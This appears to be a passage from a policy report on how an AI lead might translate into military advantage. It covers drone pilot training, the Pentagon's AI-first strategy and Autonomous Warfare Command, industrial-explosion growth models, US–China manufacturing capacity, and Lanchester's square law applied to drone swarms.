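The short American courses don't show that Americans learn faster, because most of their graduates have learned to fly and use a drone but have never flown against a real enemy's jammers. One analyst told a newsletter that at least 80% of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot. Steckler therefore leaves open whether the new schools can produce pilots good enough for a modern war.

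Schools also need enough places. Ukraine has more than 30 drone schools and trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025. The US Army's three-week course runs six times a year, so each class would need more than 8,000 students to match Ukraine. The United States has other courses and is not fighting a war like Ukraine's, but it would have to expand all of its courses greatly to use millions of drones.

Ukraine took about a year and a half to make good use of the F-16, even though it was at war, its pilots were experienced, and other air forces had flown the fighter for more than 40 years. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but the force needed several more months to fly them consistently and had crashes linked to pilot error. Part of this time was spent on politics and finding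 aircraft.

Aircraft also need mechanics. A US Air Force mechanic typically spends several months at a technical school, followed by a year or more of supervised work. Mechanics can train at the same time as pilots, so their training needn't delay the first unit if the air force starts early enough. But a shortage of experienced mechanics limits how fast an air force can add squadrons, because new mechanics need supervision.

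### What if the weapons arrive already trained?

AI might eliminate much of this delay. Training one FPV pilot takes three months, but once a program can fly as well as a pilot, engineers can load it onto 10,000 drones. The force wouldn't lose the program's skill as it does when pilots retire or forget what they learned, and engineers could use a lesson from one lost drone in the next update to all the others. AI could also write the manuals and run millions of simulated battles to find out which tactics work. On this view, past lags were long because people learn and persuade one another slowly, and a force with few people could avoid such lags.

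There is already some evidence for this. In August 2020, an AI program trained entirely in simulation beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, in a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Steckler himself thinks capable autonomy is close for large drones such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, which will fly alongside crewed fighters and has room for good sensors and computers. Cyber forces may come closest to arriving already trained. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" a whole network protection team of AI agents.

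Simulation has limits here, as it does in testing weapons. DARPA took three years to go from simulated dogfights to flying an AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16 for the first time, in September 2023. Over 21 test flights, its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of safety-critical software. Similarly, the US Navy learned from war games that a fleet should launch many aircraft at once, but Reeves needed a real carrier to find out how to park, fuel and launch them quickly enough.

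AI would probably save less time on doctrine than its writing speed suggests. American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the Army and Marine Corps published their new counterinsurgency manual in December 2006. Writing it took about a year. Most of the remaining time passed before senior leaders accepted that they needed a new manual, and drafting it instantly would not have shortened that delay. AI might have given them better evidence sooner, but officers in Iraq were already telling them that the old methods were failing.

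Commanders also have to trust AI systems. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, during the fighting between the US Navy and the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. The captain's caution was reasonable, since nobody had given him doctrine or training for the new system. Copying makes AI harder to trust in one respect, because 10,000 copies of an AI pilot share the same faults, while human pilots make different mistakes. An enemy who learns to fool one copy can fool them all until the next update.

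Too much trust is also dangerous. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by *+972 Magazine* into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person marked. Israel's military disputes parts of the investigation.

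Careful human approval need not be slow if a force assigns enough officers to it. If an officer spent half an hour on each of the 5,000 targets a day that the Maven system helps to process, about 310 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all. That is a small number for the American military. Human approval is harder when there is no time for a half-hour check, for example when a drone has seconds to classify an approaching vehicle as hostile or not. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has no rules yet on whether an autonomous weapon can fire in self-defence.

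A trained program can operate a weapon, but the weapon still needs supplies and repairs. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch medium and large drones break after about 20 launches, so a unit that launched 100 drones a day would need five new or repaired catapults daily. A crew can clear a seagull out of a ship's engine intake, but an executive at a company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that the solution is less obvious when nobody is on board. These problems hardly matter for a cheap drone that flies once, but they matter much more for autonomous ships and aircraft that must operate for months, at least until robots can do the repairs.

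The enemy will be learning too. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", including corrupting an opponent's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Ruzic describes a Chinese theory of "dissipative warfare", published in the army's newspaper in 2023 and 2025, in which the time Western forces spend on human review is an opportunity to attack. He infers China's plans largely from such public writings, so Chinese forces may be less prepared than the theory implies. Still, a program trained against an enemy's old tactics can fail on the first day of a war. AI would help engineers fix it quickly, but only after they had learned from the fighting what was wrong.

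The idea of a force that needs no training therefore works best for cyber operations, interceptors and one-way drones, which fit into a separate unit with few links to the rest of the force. It works worst for mixed forces, in which people and machines share airspace, radio frequencies and supplies. Ukraine is still recruiting thousands more pilots, even though it has strong reasons to replace them with software.

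### The Pentagon's attempt to learn faster

In January 2026, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted a strategy to reduce this kind of delay. It told the armed forces to become "AI-first" by redesigning their tactics and organisation around AI instead of adding it to existing ones (Department of War, 2026). Every service chief had 30 days to appoint an officer to develop AI and ways of fighting in tandem. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

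The seven "pace-setting projects" include Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies work together to try out new ways of fighting, and Ender's Foundry, which develops AI-driven simulations. Agent Network builds AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. Open Arsenal has the most ambitious goal, which is to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". That is plausible for a software update, such as one that lets a sensor recognise a new drone, but not for anything that needs a new factory.

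The strategy gave the projects six months, until July, to show first results to the units that would use them. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Some work may be secret, so the silence doesn't prove that the projects have failed. But measured from January, the delay is at least as long as the present AI lead, and it concerns only demonstrations.

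More people now have access to good models. On 31 August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for up to three million staff, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A task force is also helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division use AI day to day (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Neither step is evidence that any unit fights differently. The strategy calls for measuring both usage and effect on missions, but usage is much easier to count, and the Army has already rewarded a squadron for its commitment to a drone that crews didn't want.

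The military is short of the people who should help units decide what to trust. The office that oversees its use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Graduates of an Army programme for AI specialists have also had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole. The Army doesn't assign its new robotics technicians to any unit smaller than a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers.

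In the Pentagon's latest response, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Horowitz's theory gives some reason for optimism, because a new command has fewer old habits and weapons to defend. But the command could repeat the Shadow's problems if the drones it develops don't suit the units that receive them. Each service will therefore need people who understand both the drones and the units. Each is due to set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

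The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, a year after the announcement (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In 2024, Ukraine created a separate drone branch about four months after a presidential decree, though it already had many experienced drone units to put in it. The American plan also calls for new career fields in robotics. A recruit who entered one in October 2027 and trained on larger drones would not be ready for real missions before October 2028.

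## How fast could production grow if machines did all the work?

If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, industrial output might double about once a year instead of once every few decades. The first doubling of the whole economy would probably take four or five years, because today's economy makes too little of the machinery that such growth needs. These estimates cover output in general. Weapons would still have to pass tests, which could take longer than building the factories.

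Accelerating growth of this kind, in which machines build more machines without human labour, is called an industrial explosion. The limited supply of workers prevents it today, because companies can manufacture more machines but not the additional workers they usually need to run them.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought paper they call a rough note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robot factories, and eventually molecular-scale machines take over. They expect physical growth to start later than the growth of AI's mental abilities and to be slower at first, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it is trained, while making millions of robots takes years.

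### Workers directed by AI

AI-directed human labour matters most for a short AI lead, because it needs no robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just use a phone, and AI would watch them and advise each one on their task. It could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run and to coordinate the different trades on a large project. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

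| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers do as well as the best | 2-fold | In studies of mostly manual jobs, top workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Average firms do as well as the best | 3-fold | Studies put very good firms at 1.7 to 3.7 times the average |
| More people do manual work | 2-fold | Office workers change jobs after AI takes over their old ones |

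The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten. Their estimate of the gain from better-run firms looks too high. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American data to compare factories within the same industry. The factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average one from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, a gain of roughly 17%. Using that figure instead would reduce the total from twelvefold to less than fivefold, or to little more than twofold without the extra manual workers.

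On the forum LessWrong, readers of *The Industrial Explosion* disagreed about the other two factors. One doubted that many office workers would take factory jobs if they could live on benefits instead. David Manheim argued that the estimated gain per worker might be far too low, because it assumes that productivity follows a bell curve, when a few workers may be many times more productive than the rest. Benjamin Todd replied that studies of measured output usually find a bell curve, except in elite office jobs.

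Better workers also can't make a machine exceed its capacity, so even perfect advice would add little at a plant that needs few people, such as the TNT works planned for Kentucky. AI direction should help most where skilled workers are scarce, as they were at Ford's wartime bomber plant and on the Stinger missile line after its experienced assemblers retired.

### How long robots would take to double

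Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly robots and other machines could double in number once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. Both estimates are about a year.

One estimate compares the value manufacturers add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value (sales minus purchased materials and services) using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private American plant and equipment at about $27 trillion.) If all the added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, it would match the existing stock in about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6).

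Davidson and Hadshar then correct this figure. It is too short because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because it leaves out labour, which is roughly half the cost of making new equipment. They think construction time matters little, because companies have built very ambitious factories in less than a year, and they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour. Better management by AI could shorten the time by a further factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

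The estimate's main weakness is that it counts all manufactured goods as if they were machines. Much of that $2.6 trillion was food, medicine and other goods that cannot be used to build factories. The estimate also leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI control, be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.

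Five months is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If robots doubled every two years, an owner who normally spreads a factory's cost over ten years would have to recover it in two, so the factory's share of the robot's price would be five times as high. Even if that share were the robot's whole $100,000 price, the robot would then cost $500,000, and it would earn $480,000 in the two years. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then reduce it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of the robot's cost.

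They rightly put less weight on this method. It values a robot's work at today's wages, but wages for manual work would fall as robots became common, so each new robot would take longer to pay for itself.

The paper's conclusion is less firm than it first appears, because the main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year" while the appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Output of humanoid robots has recently doubled much faster, but from a very small base.

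### When each doubling speeds up the next

Growth could accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production to date doubles, a pattern called a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates that halving the cost takes 1 to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. They assume 1 to 5 for robots. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the doubling time also halves.

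Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

| Time per doubling | Years since the start, after three such doublings | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 1.5 months | 5.6 | 4,096 times |

Each set of three doublings takes half as long as the last. The total time, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years, approaches six years, so in theory output becomes unlimited by then. This would take two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and ten years if it halved after every five. In the example, the doubling time stays the same for the first three years, so a country that was six months ahead would see no acceleration before its rival caught up.

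Physical limits, such as energy, would stop the process. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots that used as little energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots that had been built when they wrote, or 30 doublings. After those doublings, the doubling time in the example would be about nine hours. They consider a minimum of days or weeks more reasonable, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence about machines.

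Learning also yields smaller gains once a process approaches the minimum energy that physics allows. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the best iron and aluminium works already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely lowered their energy use.

Some delays remain however cheap machines become, because concrete has to set and furnace linings have to cure. If capital could grow at a rate *a* with no delay, but new equipment takes a time *T* to start work, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a*e^(−*gT*). For example, a stock of machines that would double in a year without delay would take about 16 months with a six-month delay. If the machines were ten times as productive and the delay stayed the same, the stock would double in a little under four months, which is only about four times as fast.

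### What every industry buys from the others

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) addresses the main weakness of the factory estimate by tracking what each industry needs. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the mental work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such AI could also control robots, and otherwise assumes no new technology.

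The model uses input-output tables, which record how much every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining a given amount of aluminium requires. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilise again. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

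The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy run entirely by machines can grow if it reinvests everything. For example, suppose an economy has 300 identical machines. Each can make either one new machine or one load of steel a year, and a new machine needs half a load of steel. The economy grows fastest if 200 machines build new machines and 100 make steel. That adds 200 machines a year and uses all 100 loads of steel, so the stock of machines grows by two-thirds. If more machines switched to building, they would run out of steel.

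With hundreds of industries, the calculation finds the mix that lets all of them grow together at the highest rate. In symbols, *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*, where *x* lists the output of each industry and *g* is the growth rate. Per unit of output, *A* gives the materials used, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *K* the stock of equipment needed. The doubling time is 0.693/*g*.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles to growth one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times. The last column assumes that factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

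| Included in the model | Doubling time at today's hours | Doubling time around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months |
| Plus doubled costs for mining and fossil fuels | 16 months | 12 months |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Plus a share of output for people to consume | 36 months | 26 months |

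The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so an average delay of six months means construction takes about a year. Large Chinese factories now take about that long to build, and Western ones usually take about twice as long.

At the assumed price of $30,000, the cost of robots has little effect on growth, because one robot working day and night replaces about four people. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in the technical series such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's working hours. Growth would still be very fast, but these costs matter more than the article suggests.

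### The slow start

Today's economy is badly suited to such growth because it makes mostly consumer goods and services. It would first have to build the machines needed to make other machines. Machinery is about 1% of American output but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because those industries start small. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow, since it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment, so Binder uses it to measure the size of the economy. With no construction delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years if factories run around the clock and in 4.3 years at today's hours.

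More realistic assumptions lengthen the first doubling to four or five years. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes six months to start work, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million in around four years, broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's estimates of what robot makers could supply.

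Taking existing buildings and machines apart for reuse would save at most a few months, because most of them are homes, shops and hospitals, or are making things people need. Binder is measuring the growth of the whole economy. But weapons are a small part of the economy, so a government can multiply weapons output by moving machines and workers out of other industries. In the Second World War, for example, converted car factories greatly increased the output of tanks and aircraft engines.

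This model's timeline starts only once AI and robots can do every necessary job, and it includes no time for investors to react. Binder says current AI is not close to that point.

### Better methods and faster power

A robot economy could abandon production methods designed for people. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, by Binder, assumes an economy without offices, drivers' cabs or payroll departments. It also assumes cheaper, less durable equipment, since a machine built to last 30 years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. Older methods also become attractive because robot workers are cheap. A steel mill from 1947 might have needed fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it used far less machinery per ton. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

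That range is more speculative. The model removes all time spent on regulation and administration, and assumes that every kind of construction matches the fastest example on record. It also ignores queues for equipment such as turbines and transformers, because Binder reasons that a queue reflects how many orders came before rather than how long the equipment takes to build. This makes sense for an economy that has already expanded its turbine supply, but a country at the start of the process has to wait in the queue. Missile makers now seem to spend much of their lead time waiting in similar queues.

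Energy would be the next obstacle. With today's solar technology, an all-electric economy could grow at a rate of only 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a much lighter solar system whose panels last one year instead of 25. Within about ten days, it would generate as much energy as was used to make it, and a grid built from it could double in weeks. But the design assumes decades of engineering advances and uses perovskite solar cells of a type that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Even if energy were free, the rest of today's industry could grow at a rate of only about 1.5 a year, doubling in five or six months.

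### Metals, oil and chips

One LessWrong reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as demand jumped. Davidson and Hadshar had written that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. Another reader replied that for most of history people did live at the limit of how much food the land could produce.

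Binder's figures support the optimists on metals. Copper is the hardest case because miners have already used up the richest ores. The average ore now contains about 0.5% copper. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, which would take roughly three times as much equipment per ton of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

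Oil is a constraint because building four times today's stock of buildings and equipment with present methods would use up most of what remains. Burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. With nuclear power, or with solar power and four hours of battery storage, the economy would double in about 17 or 18 months instead of 11. Binder accepts a reader's point that four hours of storage is not enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

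Readers also suggested that advanced chips would run short, because the industry is complex and its machines take a long time to make. Binder replied that chip factories are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could afford to build many extra ones early. Binder is right about the cost, but more money can't always shorten the wait for a specialised machine. One reader thought chips might become the limit only after several doublings, and Binder conceded that such a shortage might not show up in the tables because they count chipmaking as part of a larger industry.

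The same problem is worse for weapons. Input-output tables combine thousands of products into a few hundred industries, which can hide dependence on a single plant. The US Army, for example, relies on one plant for nitroguanidine, an essential propellant ingredient, and might still do so even if the chemical industry doubled every year. A robot workforce could build a second plant much faster than people can, but somebody would have to order it and show that its product was safe to use.

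### The jobs that machines cannot do

Suppose machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks and people must still do the last one. Binder points out that the people freed from the other tasks could all move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, this growth would take more than four years, and by then AI could probably do the remaining task as well.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give reasons to take the last task more seriously. They calculate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with the machines they already had improving at the same pace. They explain this with "weak links". When tasks depend on one another, the slowest ones limit total output, however well machines do the rest.

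Their finding that most growth came from giving machines new tasks fits Binder's model of full automation. It also suggests that partial automation will raise output less than expected. A missile plant with excellent assembly robots but no automated way to inspect motors would mostly accumulate uninspected motors.

Binder's argument also assumes that people can learn the remaining task. Most factory workers could learn to pack boxes, but few could soon replace an explosives chemist. And extra people help only with work that can be divided among them. A thousand more engineers could run many missile trials at once, but they could not shorten a test in which a motor is stored for a year to see whether its propellant cracks.

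### Rules, demand and delay

Safety rules and planning laws would slow the growth of robot industry. Binder doubts that they could stop it, because states and countries that allowed it would gain the factories and profits, while those that refused would fall behind. Binder's interview with Forethought presents annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. The tables partly support this. With machines working around the clock, an average delay of two years before buildings come into use lengthens the doubling time only from 11 months to about 17, although it would slow the first doubling more.

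Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast that covers the whole century, but it doesn't hold for a country with a six-month lead, because even one year spent on permits would be twice as long as that lead.

Another objection is that growth needs customers. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that governments could use any amount of output in an arms race. But weapons don't build factories, so spending on them slows growth. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

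Vasco Grilo, introducing a podcast about the model from *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), accepts that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks this is very little evidence of how likely one is. That is a fair reading, because the model calculates what an economy could do if its owners invested for growth and every necessary machine worked, without estimating the chance of either.

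### From general output to tested weapons

Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from shells to drones, without needing defence workers. The argument is most convincing for weapons that already exist and use ordinary parts. Once robots could assemble electronics and small motors, a government could use them to build cheap attack drones almost immediately, though someone would still have to fill the warheads with explosives.

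The argument from overall growth is less convincing for a new missile. Epoch AI argues that general growth is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. It proposes that researchers instead define one technology precisely, state what AI and robots can do, and then estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's solar power system. An equivalent study of a missile would have to include the propellant, the seeker and the test range.

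The invented missile schedule from the start of the report gives a rough idea of what such a study might find. With fast design and a factory built during testing, the first missiles were ready for use after 56.4 months. If robots built the factory in six months instead of 24, the first missiles would arrive no sooner, because testing would continue for 30 months after the factory was finished. If testing took 18 months instead of 36, the faster factory would save six months, cutting the total from 44.4 months to 38.4.

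Automation helps much more with producing large quantities. At 40 missiles a month, the navy in that example waits another 50 months for all 2,000. A robot-built plant ten times as large would make them in five months, so the whole programme would end after about 61 months instead of 106, though a navy that only needed to arm one ship would gain nothing.

Cheaper production could also shorten testing. If missiles cost a tenth as much, engineers could afford many more trials and fix faults sooner, and it would become feasible to run the 299 straight successful tests needed to demonstrate 99% reliability. Robots could also build more radars and test stands, but they could not create another 400 kilometres of empty sea or airspace. Long-range missiles would still have to share the existing ranges unless a government closed more sea and airspace to other users.

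## Can a rival with more factories offset a lead in design?

In a standard model of combat, a force with three times as many aircraft can match one whose aircraft are nine times as deadly. China has the factories to try to outnumber the United States in this way. If machines did all the work, American output could eventually overtake China's, but the United States would probably need an AI lead of years, and its lead is about six months.

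### What the two countries make

China accounts for about 28% of world manufacturing and the United States for about 17%, according to World Bank data in Aris (2026), *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*. In 2004 the United States had 22%, and China had less than a third of its present share. *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts China's share at nearly 30% in 2025.

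China's manufacturing value added is about 1.65 times that of the United States, according to World Bank figures. This ratio probably understates China's advantage in making weapons, because it counts medicines and snack food as well as motors and machine tools.

The gap in new factory equipment is much wider. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). American factories installed nearly 38,500, about a ninth as many, according to Li's *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (2026). Chinese metal and machinery firms, whose work is close to arms production, installed 78,700, about twice as many as all of American industry.

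Shipbuilding is even more lopsided. In September 2026, Chinese yards held 64% of the world's orders, South Korean yards 19% and Japanese yards 6%, adjusted for the work each type of ship needs, according to MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026). American yards usually have well under 1%. Chinese yards have about four years of work on order, so building warships quickly would displace merchant ships, though Beijing could order the yards to do it. Merchant ships have no radars or missile launchers, so these figures overstate how many warships China could build.

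Chinese companies also supply over 80% of the world's commercial drones and 90% of those sold in the United States, according to Steckler. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in drone motors, missile fins and radars. It also controls most of the refining and component making for electric car batteries, according to Beyond the Horizon's *2025 USCC Report*.

Much of this follows from deliberate policy. China's Made in China 2025 plan set targets for ten key technologies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Made in China 2025* (2025) that China had met or exceeded many of the targets and usually made large gains even where it fell short.

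### Chinese parts in American weapons

American dependence on China is most visible in drones. Steckler reports that many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio and cut off its battery supply. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone and expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers.

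More expensive weapons have the same problem. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for about a month after learning that a magnet in the aircraft's power unit contained a Chinese alloy. It then issued a waiver and resumed deliveries because the magnet posed no threat to safety or security. The waiver would not have helped if China had stopped selling the alloy.

Replacing Chinese parts is possible but expensive. Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer as saying that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", which he attributes to the limits on Chinese components. That may be an extreme case, but American factory workers also earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. Allies can help. Ukraine's Skyfall, with a British partner, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than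 ten points ahead of the runner-up. But Ukraine still needs Chinese parts too.

The United States and its allies dominate the market for the advanced chips that give drones their autonomy. Drones need far more of the simple chips used for flight control, sensors and radios, and China is on course to control the market for those. In a long war, each side could therefore deprive the other of parts.

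Building an AI lead can even slow weapons production. Blue Water Autonomy, which makes unmanned ships, competes with data centre builders for Caterpillar engines, because data centres use the same engines in their generators.

### Numbers against quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that when everyone can shoot at any enemy, doubling the size of a force makes it four times as powerful, because it has twice the firepower and the enemy's fire is spread over twice as many targets. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that before machine guns and modern artillery, a force twice as large was only twice as powerful.

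Suppose one side has *A* aircraft that each destroy enemy aircraft at a rate *a*, and the other has *B* aircraft that each do so at a rate *b*. The first side loses *bB* aircraft per unit of time and the second loses *aA*, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, the side with the larger product of lethality and the square of its numbers wins.

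RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI. Its example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, has 300 advanced autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. The fighters are nine times as deadly.

The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones therefore win, with about 304 left (the square root of the difference). They lose 646 drones to destroy 300 fighters, so each fighter destroys about two drones. Each would destroy nine only if the two sides stayed equal in number.

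The ninefold advantage comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as deadly as the American P-51D, a propeller fighter. Heitzenrater and colleagues suggest that this is about as large an advantage as anyone can expect against a sophisticated enemy. That is a judgement based on history, and AI designers might achieve a larger advantage. A rival would need five times as many aircraft to cancel a 25-fold advantage.

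AI makes large air fleets more affordable because robotic aircraft need no cockpit or pilot training and can be stored like missiles. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy 1,410 of these robots, and each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as deadly as each robot for the two forces to be evenly matched. The cheaper aircraft in this comparison is American, so China would not necessarily have the larger fleet. However, although the United States has the designs for a cheap force, it may lack the factories to build it.

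The square law assumes that every aircraft can find the enemy and shoot from the start. If the advanced fighters can fire from beyond the drones' range, or if the drones arrive a few at a time, numbers matter less. If strength grew only in proportion to numbers, 300 fighters, each nine times as deadly as a drone, would be worth 2,700 drones and would easily beat 950. Lucas and Turkes (2004) fitted Lanchester's equations to daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes in the Second World War, and none of the basic versions fitted well. The law is more useful for showing how numbers can make up for quality than for predicting who wins.

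Some Chinese military writers have drawn the same conclusion as RAND. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 article in the Chinese army's newspaper that uses the square law to argue for winning with large swarms of cheap drones. According to the article, this depends on cost control, mass production and a steady supply to units. One newspaper article is weak evidence of China's plans, but Chinese industry is well placed to meet these conditions.

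### RAND's other three competitions

Heitzenrater and colleagues also compare hiding with finding, central with local command, and cyber attack with cyber defence. They expect AI to help forces hide as well as search. A "fog of war machine" would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and move real units when no satellite was overhead. The side with more factories should be able to make more decoys and so waste more of its enemy's missiles.

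They argue that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

They expect armed forces to keep the present compromise on command, in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them. AI makes both levels more capable, but each still knows things the other doesn't.

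Crippling a rival's factories through their computers would take no new weapons, so cyberattacks are one of the fastest ways for a country to use a short AI lead. Some researchers think AI could eventually favour defenders by writing code with fewer flaws, although attackers may target the defenders' own AI. If defenders do gain the advantage, the leading country will lose this option.

ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but the study is a preliminary assessment and is much less confident. More broadly, it concludes that the advantage might go to whichever side reorganises its forces best, even if the other has better algorithms. MIT's summary of the study recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

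### How long the leader needs to catch up

Suppose a rival makes *R* times as much as the leader each year. The leader's output doubles every *T*₁ years and the rival's every *T*₂ years. Their yearly outputs match when 2^(*t*/*T*₁) = *R* × 2^(*t*/*T*₂), which gives:

*t* = log₂(*R*) / (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)

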